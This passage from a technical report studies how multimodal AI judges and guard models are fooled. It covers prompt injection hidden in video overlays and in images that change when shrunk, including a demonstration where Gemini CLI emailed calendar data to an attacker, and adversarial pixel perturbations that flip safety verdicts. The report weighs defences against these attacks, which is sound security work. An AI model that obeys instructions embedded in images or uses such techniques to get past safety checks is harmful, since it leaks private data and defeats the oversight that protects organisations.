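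The researchers used 100 short clips and asked about things such as bleeding, polyps and needles left in the patient. In the attack, a small box in the corner of the video showed a false result, styled as the output of another detection program. For example, the false result might be that no bleeding had been detected when the patient was visibly bleeding. In a separate condition, the researchers typed a similar false statement into the prompt.

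| Model | Accuracy, no attack | False statement typed in the prompt | False result displayed throughout the video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% | 45% | 50% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74% | 26% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 70% | 21% | 16% |
| o4-mini-high | 65% | 21% | 24% |

Instructions written in the image did about as much damage as instructions typed in the prompt. A filter on typed text could have prevented, at most, the losses in the middle column.

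Like the false exchange rate in the spreadsheet test, the box also contained no command, so a filter that looks for commands would probably miss it. The equivalent on a scanned document is a fake stamp reading "cleared for release". An access judge can't simply ignore such stamps, because it has to take real ones into account.

On ten clips without bleeding, a box falsely claiming that there was bleeding also reduced Qwen's accuracy, from 70% to 3%. Someone who wanted to disrupt an office could use the same kind of text to make a judge refuse files that people need.

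Zhang and colleagues then asked the models to assess the colour, flow, source and quantity of blood before giving a verdict. With the false result on screen, the models also got many of these intermediate steps wrong. For o4-mini-high, accuracy on flow fell from 73% to 37%. The researchers suggest monitoring for conflicts between a model's reasoning and its verdict. This would catch some attacks, because the models usually still recognised the colour of blood. But when the false text has also changed the intermediate steps, the reasoning and the verdict agree, so the explanation will seem coherent to a reader.

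### Text that appears when the picture shrinks

In both medical studies, the picture that a person could open contained the hostile words. In *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), the security company Trail of Bits instead made images that look harmless at full size but reveal written instructions when software shrinks them for the model.

Software that shrinks a picture calculates each pixel of the small version from a few pixels of the large one. The simplest method, nearest-neighbour scaling, picks one. When it reduces a picture to a quarter of its width and height, it keeps one pixel in 16. The other 15 largely determine what a person sees at full size but have no effect on what the model receives. More complex methods average several pixels but give some more weight than others, so a few pixels can still affect the result disproportionately.

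Trail of Bits demonstrated the attack on several products, including Gemini's web interface, Google Assistant on an Android phone and Vertex AI Studio, Google's tool for developers. The most serious demonstration used Gemini CLI, a command-line assistant, connected to the automation service Zapier. When a user uploaded an ordinary-looking image, the assistant emailed data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker. The assistant needed no confirmation because the default Zapier configuration approved every action automatically.

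The demonstrations show that the person who submits an image and the model that reads it can see different words. Gemini CLI had no preview. Vertex AI Studio displayed the full-size image instead of the shrunken one, so even a careful user would not have seen what the model read. The post gives no success rates, however, and the researchers first had to work out which shrinking method each product used.

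Trail of Bits recommends limiting the dimensions of uploaded images instead of shrinking them. An access system could reject oversized images or ask for a smaller copy, although this would be inconvenient for an archive full of large scans. If the software must transform an image, the company recommends showing the user what the model receives.

### Filtering the words

An operator can run OCR on an image and pass the extracted text through an ordinary text filter. The operator should scan the shrunken image as well as the original, because OCR on the original alone can miss the words that Trail of Bits hid.

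The OCR software also needs to read everything the judge can read, which is hard with handwriting, small print and faint text. The dark grey words in the cancer study differed from their background by only 17 steps on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. GPT-4o could evidently read them, but Clusmann and colleagues didn't test whether OCR could. If an operator switches to a judge that can read fainter or smaller text, a filter that used to work may miss instructions that the new judge can read.

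Even perfect OCR only extracts the words, and the filter must still detect that they are hostile. Zhang and colleagues suggest checking video for embedded text before a model sees it, which makes sense where text is rare. A scanned contract is almost entirely text, much of it instructions such as "do not copy" and "return to the legal department". Flagging every instruction would flag a large share of the archive, while a filter that allows ordinary office phrases will also allow a fake stamp worded the same way.

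A second AI model used as a filter can make subtler distinctions than a list of phrases, but Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* objects that an attacker may be able to fool it too. The second model's failure in the cancer study supports this objection, although that model was no newer than the first.

In July 2026, DeepKeep, an AI security company, said it had found a vulnerability in more recent models, which it calls InkJect, in which instructions inside images cause models to take unauthorised actions. IT-Online reports the company's claim that the safeguards AI developers have built against hostile text do not extend to images. ThreatCluster's *DeepKeep Reveals InkJect* lists GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as affected, but its summary gives neither a success rate nor a test method, so "affected" could mean that a model obeyed once in a hundred attempts or every time. DeepKeep also has a commercial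 interest in the finding. The claim is plausible given the earlier experiments, but it doesn't establish whether newer models have become harder to fool.

### Showing a person the processed picture

A reviewer who sees the exact version of an image that the model received can catch words that appear only when the image is shrunk. The system should store that version with the verdict so that someone investigating a suspicious grant later doesn't have to reconstruct it.

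If the requester will receive the original image, the reviewer needs it as well as the shrunken version, which may have lost small print.

A person looking at the correct version of a scan can still overlook dark grey words on a black background. In the surgical study, the standard box and a false result styled as a routine equipment reading each reduced o4-mini-high's accuracy on ten bleeding clips from 80% to 50%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that having a person watch the video isn't a sufficient safeguard, though they didn't test how many surgeons would spot the text.

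The reviewer also has to see some of the requests that the judge grants, such as those for files that an outsider supplied or that are about to leave the company. In the invented firm, a person rechecked only the judge's 250 or so refusals each month. An instruction that makes the judge answer "allow" would put the request among the roughly 9,750 that nobody rechecked. Having the judge defer uncertain cases wouldn't necessarily help, because a model that accepts the false statement may be confident in its verdict.

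### Limiting what the verdict can trigger

OWASP's latest *Top 10 for LLM Applications* (2026), published on 3 August, ranks prompt injection first. The entry covers instructions hidden in images, audio and video. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) describes this kind of attack as increasingly viable and mostly undefended.

The ranking is partly a matter of opinion, because OWASP gave a vote by practitioners three quarters of the weight and a collection of 7,714 recorded incidents one quarter. By incident count alone, prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten. OWASP attributes this to good defences, which prevent attacks from becoming recorded incidents. The count could also be low because few people attempted such attacks or because victims failed to notice them.

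OWASP acknowledges that there is no reliable way to prevent prompt injection, according to HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*. Invicti quotes its advice to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and to design the surrounding system so that a fooled model can't do serious damage. Respan describes a further recommendation that a fixed policy engine recheck each privileged action before it happens.

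An access system could first apply a fixed rule, using roles and labels that the file's author cannot edit. The model could then refuse or defer a request that the rule allows, but not grant one that the rule forbids. If text in an image tricked the model into answering "allow", the attacker would get only the access that the rule already permitted. The disadvantage is that unlabelled scans, which gave the organisation a reason to use the model, would stay closed until a person labelled them.

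A less strict design limits what the model's approval can do. The approval might let an employee view a scan on screen, while sending the scan outside the company still requires a person's approval. The model could also be allowed to raise a file's sensitivity label but not lower it. An instruction inside an image then couldn't get a confidential file relabeled as public, but it could still make the model mark harmless files as secret, so the operator needs a quick way to correct false denials.

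The operator should also start a fresh session for each file. In the cancer study, an instruction on one image sometimes changed the model's answer about the next image. An access judge that handles a whole folder in one session could have the same problem.

HackerDNA's account recommends checking a design for what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. An access judge can easily have all three, because it reads company files, outsiders may have written some of them, and its approval can release a file. Requiring separate permission for external release removes the third. But an OWASP researcher quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* warns that attacks have worked with only two of the three. An employee who tricks the judge into showing him the payroll file, for example,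 gets the data without any external release.

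## Altered pixels that change a model's verdict

A reviewer who looks at the image the model received can, at least in principle, find any words planted in it. An adversarial perturbation is harder to spot because it is a faint, wordless pattern spread across the image, which most people would take for camera noise if they noticed it at all. A perturbed payroll screenshot also stays readable to its recipient, whereas one that an employee has blurred enough to get past a scanner does not.

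Researchers have measured the effect of altered pixels mostly on guard models, which look for harmful content, and on models that score pictures for quality or safety. These results are only indirect evidence about access decisions, because no experiment included a requester or a policy on who may see a file.

### What 8/255 means

Software stores a colour picture as a long list of numbers, three for each pixel, which give the brightness of its red, green and blue parts on a scale from 0 to 255. If $x$ is that list, the attacker adds a second list $\delta$ to get the altered picture $x'$:

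$$x' = x + \delta, \qquad |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon \text{ for every } i.$$

The limit $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) is the most that any single number may change. Researchers usually write it as a fraction of the full scale, so 8/255 allows a change of up to 8 steps, or about 3% of the range. A mid-grey value of 128 can then become anything from 120 to 136. For comparison, the dark grey words in the cancer study differed from their background by 17 steps.

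The limit applies to each number separately, so the attacker may change all of them at once. A picture of 896 by 896 pixels has about 2.4 million of these numbers. If each change shifts the model's answer very slightly in the same direction, the combined effect can be large.

NVIDIA altered the pixels in a photo of a red traffic light to change PaliGemma 2's answer to the fixed question "should I stop or go?" The model answers "stop" to the original photo and "go" to the altered one. Early in the search for a suitable pixel pattern, the model's scores for the two words still favoured "stop" by odds of about 4 to 1. By the end, they favoured "go" by about 3,400 to 1. Deferral by token probability would probably not have caught the error, because the final odds were so high.

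NVIDIA also got the model to answer "eject", which the designer of a stop-or-go system might not have anticipated. The software around an access judge should therefore grant a request only when the answer is exactly "allow", and refuse or defer otherwise.

This test used one photo and one small model, and the attacker had full access to the model and knew the question. When NVIDIA confined the change to a white square to imitate a printed sticker, the sticker would have needed pixel-perfect placement to work. Attackers can make such patches more robust, but someone who has to hand a clerk a sheet of paper for scanning is still at a disadvantage compared with someone who uploads a file.

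### What the attacker has to know

NVIDIA's demonstration was a white-box attack, prepared with full access to the target model's weights. With the weights, an attacker can calculate how each pixel affects the answer. An attacker without them can prepare the picture on a model whose weights are available and hope it also works on the target, or submit pictures to the target and learn from its verdicts. The second method usually takes many attempts, which an operator can count, limit and investigate.

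A company that runs its judge on its own computers, as TorchSight's users do, generally has to use a model whose weights anyone can download, so an attacker can test attacks on the same weights beforehand.

### Llama Guard 3 Vision

Meta researchers ran an early test on a multimodal guard model. *Llama Guard 3 Vision* (Chi, Karn and colleagues, 2024) describes the model, which is built on the 11-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 and checks conversations about images. It can classify either the user's prompt, which consists of text and a picture, or a chatbot's reply. The researchers attacked their own model with white-box access, using 100 harmful conversations and changing only the pictures.

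| Largest change allowed | Harmful prompts passed as safe | Harmful replies passed as safe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 6% |
| 8/255 | 70% | 22% |
| 128/255 | 82% | 27% |
| 255/255 (any picture at all) | 82% | 27% |

The rise from 21% to 70% therefore applies only to content moderation of prompts. On Meta's larger internal test, the model missed about 38% of harmful prompts without any attack, so these 100 were probably easier than average, and the 21% may be a little lower than the model's usual miss rate.

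Harmful replies were harder to disguise because the model could read them as text, which the altered picture left unchanged. In a parallel test with text attacks, the guard model also did worst when the attacker could alter what it was judging. A calculated string of characters added to the user's prompt raised the share of harmful prompts passed as safe from 4% to 72%, but the share of harmful replies only from 16% to 30%. When the string was in the reply, 75% of harmful replies passed.

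An access judge is often judging the file itself. If an employee wants to send out a screenshot, and the screenshot is the main evidence of how sensitive it is, the figures for prompts are the closer comparison. A judge that also weighs a role and a label that the attacker cannot change is more like the guard model reading a reply, although misses on replies still more than tripled at 8/255.

Chi and colleagues regard their results as a reasonable upper bound for practical attacks, partly because a real attacker may not know the chatbot's reply. They add that an attacker has to get past the chatbot's own safeguards as well as the guard model. An access judge may have no second safeguard behind it. Their advice includes limiting images in safety-critical applications, but an organisation that wants the model to judge scans can hardly do that.

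### Three ways to get a verdict

A newer study tests models in a role closer to that of an access judge. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges*, present a test framework called RobustMLLMJudge, published in June 2026. Its judges give each picture a score from 0 to 100, either for quality (how well it matches a description) or for safety (how well it complies with a content policy). They arrive at the score in one of three ways:

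- **Token probability.** The judge answers a yes-or-no question about the whole picture, and software turns the probability of "yes" into a score. One version combines several such questions.
- **Many small questions.** Software splits the description or policy into separate conditions, asks the model about each and combines the answers.
- **A prompted rating.** The model writes down a number, sometimes with its reasons.

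An access judge could answer "Is this file confidential?", go through a checklist (such as whether the file names a customer or shows an unpublished price), or rate the file's sensitivity.

The researchers built their judges on two open models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The attacker knew the policy and the scoring method but could change only the picture. Calculated perturbations could change it by at most 8/255. The researchers compared their own new attack with nine older or simpler ones, ranging from blurring the picture to perturbations adapted from earlier attacks.

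In the quality tests, which used 750 generated pictures, seven of the nine older methods never raised an average score by more than 1.7 points. Laying the description over the picture as translucent text raised one score by 7.9 points, and the best older perturbation raised one by 16.8. The new method raised LLaVA's yes-or-no score from 63.0 to 98.6, but it raised LLaVA's prompted ratings, which were already high, by only 0.7 to 4 points. It raised all six of Qwen's quality scores by 9 to 14 points.

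The quality scores matter to people who rank image generators, but the safety scores are more relevant to a judge that has to block some requests. The researchers tested these with 1,750 unsafe images, 750 from the HADES collection and 1,000 from T2I-RiskyPrompt. A working judge should give such images low scores. The table shows the average score before and after the new attack.

| How the judge reached its verdict | LLaVA, HADES | Qwen, HADES | T2I-RiskyPrompt |
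|---|---|---|---|
| One yes-or-no question | 62.3 → 83.4 | 46.5 → 86.2 | 30.0 → 86.0 |
| Several general yes-or-no questions | 40.1 → 64.8 | 32.1 → 60.2 | 12.7 → 51.9 |
| Policy split into small questions | 59.6 → 60.6 | 81.8 → 98.7 | 72.0 → 96.0 |
| Rating from a short prompt | 78.1 → 80.3 | 27.9 → 83.3 | 9.5 → 73.9 |
| Rating from a detailed policy | 71.3 → 77.2 | 11.2 → 54.9 | 5.3 → 32.0 |

(The last column covers a single model, probably Qwen, judging by the low starting scores.)

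Some of these judges did not work even before the attack. LLaVA's short ratings of unsafe images already averaged 78 out of 100, so their small rise to 80 does not show robustness. Qwen's checklist also started high, at 82. The attack did the most damage to judges that had worked. Qwen's short rating, for example, rose from 27.9 to 83.3. Scores under the detailed policy stayed lowest on Qwen and T2I-RiskyPrompt, but they still rose to about five and six times their starting level.

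The average scores aren't enough to calculate how many requests would be wrongly granted. An average of 60 might mean that every image scored 60, or that 60% scored 100 and the rest scored zero. The number that pass also depends on the operator's pass mark.

Rewording the question is unlikely to help much. The single yes-or-no question asked whether the picture contained harmful content, so a "yes" lowered the safety score. The researchers had designed the attack to get "yes" answers to questions about harmless scenes, but here it made "yes" less likely. The model apparently mistook the picture for something harmless, which is worse than a habit of agreeing. The attack was also not tailored to any particular safety prompt, so keeping the judge's instructions secret would probably offer little protection.

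### Attacks prepared on another model

All of that assumes the attacker has the judge's own weights. Wang and colleagues also tested pictures prepared on one model against other models. Pictures prepared on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen raised the quality scores given by the 32-billion-parameter Qwen by 3.6 to 11.4 points. Pictures prepared on the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA raised the scores given by the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA by 1.4 to 13.4 points.

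Pictures prepared on Qwen raised three of GPT-5's quality ratings by 0.02, 0.22 and 0.70 points. Wang and colleagues seem much too generous in presenting this as a success against a commercial model, since plain random noise shifted some of Qwen's own quality scores by as much as 0.8. Their "black-box" test measures only whether the effect transfers from Qwen to GPT-5, because they didn't use GPT-5's replies to improve the pictures. It doesn't show what an attacker could achieve with many queries. They report no safety scores for GPT-5.

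The safety results for specialised evaluators are more worrying. PerspectiveVision is a safety evaluator trained from LLaVA, and pictures prepared on the public LLaVA raised its average score for unsafe HADES images from 26.5 to 60.7. LLaVA-Reward was trained from Qwen2.5-VL, despite its name, and pictures prepared on Qwen raised its score from 34.8 to 61.7. So even if a company keeps its fine-tuned model private, attackers can still practise effectively on the public model it was trained from. The Belgian poster prototype reads its logos with Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which belongs to the same family, though Wang and colleagues didn't test that size.

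Closed models may still be vulnerable to transfer attacks despite the GPT-5 result. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 paper, *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, whose subtitle reports a success rate of over 90% against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. Its method instead aims to make one picture resemble another in the model's internal representation. That may be more useful than a higher safety score to someone who wants a payroll sheet to pass as a lunch menu.

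### Making harmless files look forbidden

Chi and colleagues remark in a footnote that an attacker could also make a guard model classify safe conversations as unsafe, but that this "does not seem to be a useful goal". Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) disagree in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, a paper for the KDD data-mining conference. In their scenario, an attacker publishes altered pictures of ordinary things, and the guard model blocks legitimate requests from people who download and use them.

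The test used four guard models, with white-box access, and everyday photos from two public collections (100 sampled from each, then filtered). GPT-4o-mini wrote ten realistic requests for each photo, which the attacker didn't know in advance. For a picture of a small teal van, the requests included repainting the van red and guessing which country it was in. The table shows how often the guard model classified an altered photo and its request as unsafe, with the range across the two collections.

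| Guard model | Change up to 8/255 | Change up to 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 78.4–80.5% | 82.8–84.3% |
| LLaVA-Guard | 74.0–77.5% | 78.7–79.2% |
| Qwen-Guard | 78.4–80.6% | 83.2–85.9% |
| ShieldVLM | 70.4–72.8% | 75.6–77.2% |

The paper's headline range of 78% to 84% matches the results for Llama Guard 3 Vision, while the range across all four models is 70% to 86%. With unaltered photos, the rate was almost zero, but only because the researchers had replaced any request that triggered a flag by itself.

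When the attacker knew the wording in advance, the success rate rose to between 92% and 99%. A fixed question template makes a judge more consistent, but if its wording leaks, an attacker can prepare for that exact question.

Shi and colleagues could also choose which category of harm the model reported. About 80% of their attempts to make Llama Guard flag a harmless photo as a violent crime succeeded, and the rate was similar for sex-related crime. If an access system records why it refuses files, the same kind of attack could make it log a holiday photo as stolen medical records and trigger an investigation of whoever sent it.

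The more ordinary harm is extra work for the people who review refusals. In the invented firm, the judge refused about 250 requests a month, and 19% of those refusals were correct. Suppose that 500 legitimate requests a month now involve altered pictures, such as photos from a supplier's brochure, and that the judge refuses 80% of these requests. False denials rise from 199 to 589 a month. Reviewers must then open about 640 files instead of 250, and only 7% of the refusals are correct.

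That makes the reviewer even more likely to approve an illegitimate request in the same queue. The operator may also make the judge less strict to stop the complaints. Shi and colleagues expect some frustrated users to switch off the safety check. In a hospital, wrongly refusing a scan can cause harm before any reviewer gets to it.

Pictures prepared to fool one of the four guard models fooled the others only 0.7% to 3.7% of the time, probably because the models use different vision encoders. Shi and colleagues consider this an advantage for an attacker who wants to disrupt a competitor's service but not their own. A defender could also benefit by running two guard models with different encoders and sending a file to a person when the models disagree. The researchers did not test whether an attacker who knew about both models could prepare a picture that fools both.

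It is also unclear how visible the changes are. Shi and colleagues describe the altered photos as indistinguishable from the originals, but their evidence is sample pictures and a software measure of visual difference, and they report no test with viewers. On that measure, where zero means identical, the photos scored 0.21 at 8/255 and 0.31 at 16/255. A pattern that is hard to see in a street scene might well be visible on the blank margins of a scanned letter.

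### Training the encoder on altered pictures

Choosing a more accurate model does not reliably protect against altered pixels. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos, 2025) compared LLaVA-1.5-13B with Llama 3.2 Vision on questions about photos. Llama was less accurate on the original photos but lost less accuracy under attack, particularly when the pixel changes were larger.

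A better-supported approach is to replace the vision encoder. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (June 2026), Malik, Naseer and Khan tried several replacements in LLaVA. The standard encoder, CLIP, is trained to match pictures with captions. The robust encoders are also trained on deliberately altered pictures. FARE, an existing robust version, stays close to the original CLIP so that it fits into models built for CLIP. AdvXLCLIP-L was trained on altered pictures from the start, using a very large collection of images and captions from the web.

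The table shows how often LLaVA answered questions about pictures correctly. The attack could change each pixel value by up to 8/255, and any wrong answer counted as a success. The last two columns cover one of the four question sets, in which the model must read text in photos.

| Vision encoder | All questions, original pictures | All questions, attacked | Reading text, original pictures | Reading text, attacked |
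|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (standard) | 54.5% | 0% | 42.9% | 0% |
| FARE | 48.5% | 14.2% | 31.0% | 5.7% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 51.9% | 25.9% | 39.0% | 16.4% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, with further training of the rest of the model on altered pictures | 49.4% | 30.2% | 36.3% | 18.4% |

These attackers had full access to the defended model, so the gains already allow for someone who knows about the defence. The gains are large compared with zero, and AdvXLCLIP-L loses less than three points of accuracy on original pictures. On reading text, a larger version of the encoder scored 42.3% without an attack, compared with 42.9% for CLIP, and 17.8% under attack. But even the best-defended model answered fewer than a third of the questions correctly when attacked, and fewer than a fifth of those about text, which an access judge would mostly be reading.

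Malik and colleagues also tested attacks meant to produce one particular caption, which are closer to an attempt to make a judge answer "allow". With the standard encoder, the attacks succeeded almost every time. The robust encoder with web-scale training largely stopped them, even at 8/255, while FARE mostly failed to at that level. The test used only 25 pictures with three target captions each. It may also overstate how well the encoder would protect a judge, since Wang and colleagues argue that a single word is an easier target than a long text.

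An attacker who can choose the caption a model produces for an image may also be able to make a model used for attribute extraction label a confidential scan "public".

Training an existing judge on altered pictures isn't enough to get these gains. When Malik and colleagues tried this with the standard encoder, accuracy on original pictures fell from 54.5% to 36.5%, and accuracy under the strongest attack stayed at zero. The encoder has to be robust first, so an operator who rents a closed model can't use this defence unless the developer has already built it in.

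### Random noise, and attackers who expect it

Changing the picture before it reaches the judge takes much less compute. A perturbation depends on a precise pattern, so random noise or random cropping may disrupt that pattern, while the model can still recognise what the picture shows.

Malik and colleagues found that adding random noise to attacked pictures raised the standard LLaVA's performance from near zero to about the level of the robust models, with little loss on original pictures. Their measurements suggest that this worked because the noise shifted the features of attacked pictures back towards those of the originals, while shifting the features of ordinary pictures much less. The similarity between an attacked picture's features and its original's rose from 0.53 to 0.71, where 1 means that the two sets of features point in the same direction. Warning the model in the prompt that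 the picture might have been altered made little difference.

They also tested an attacker who knew that the system added noise and prepared for it, and the defence still helped substantially. They concede that it does not hold against an attacker who has full access and adapts to the whole defended system, so they call it a "black-box" defence. This is yet another sense of the term, because their attacker has the model's weights and lacks only full knowledge of how the picture is processed before it reaches the model.

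In the study of false alarms, however, compressing the altered photos as JPEGs lowered the attack's success rate on Llama Guard only from 78.4% to 71.2%, and smoothing them lowered it only to 61.4%, even though the attacker had not prepared for either.

RobustMLLMJudge includes a direct test of an attacker who does prepare, but only on Qwen's yes-or-no quality score. With no defense in place, the attack raised that score by 13.6 points.

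| Processing before the judge sees the picture | Gain, attacker unprepared | Gain, attacker prepared for such processing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.6 | 13.5 |
| JPEG compression | 11.7 | 16.1 |
| Blur | 9.5 | 14.7 |
| Random cropping | 4.5 | 12.4 |

Random cropping removed two thirds of the first attacker's gain but very little of the second's. The prepared attacker did better with compression or blur in place than with no defence.

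The two studies are hard to compare. Malik and colleagues used noise instead of cropping and measured whether the model could still answer questions, whereas Wang and colleagues measured a score that the attacker wanted to push in one direction. A judge's verdict is more like that score. An operator could reasonably add a random transformation, since it takes little compute and makes attacks harder, particularly those using images prepared on a different model. But the operator shouldn't expect it to stop an insider who knows how the system works.

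Both also tested the defences on photos and generated pictures. On a scan, the noise or cropping could remove a faint "confidential" stamp along with the perturbation. The operator could run the judge on the original and several randomly changed copies, and send the file to a person if the verdicts differ. Each decision would then require several runs of the judge, and an attacker who expected the changes could still craft a perturbation that produces the same wrong verdict on every copy.
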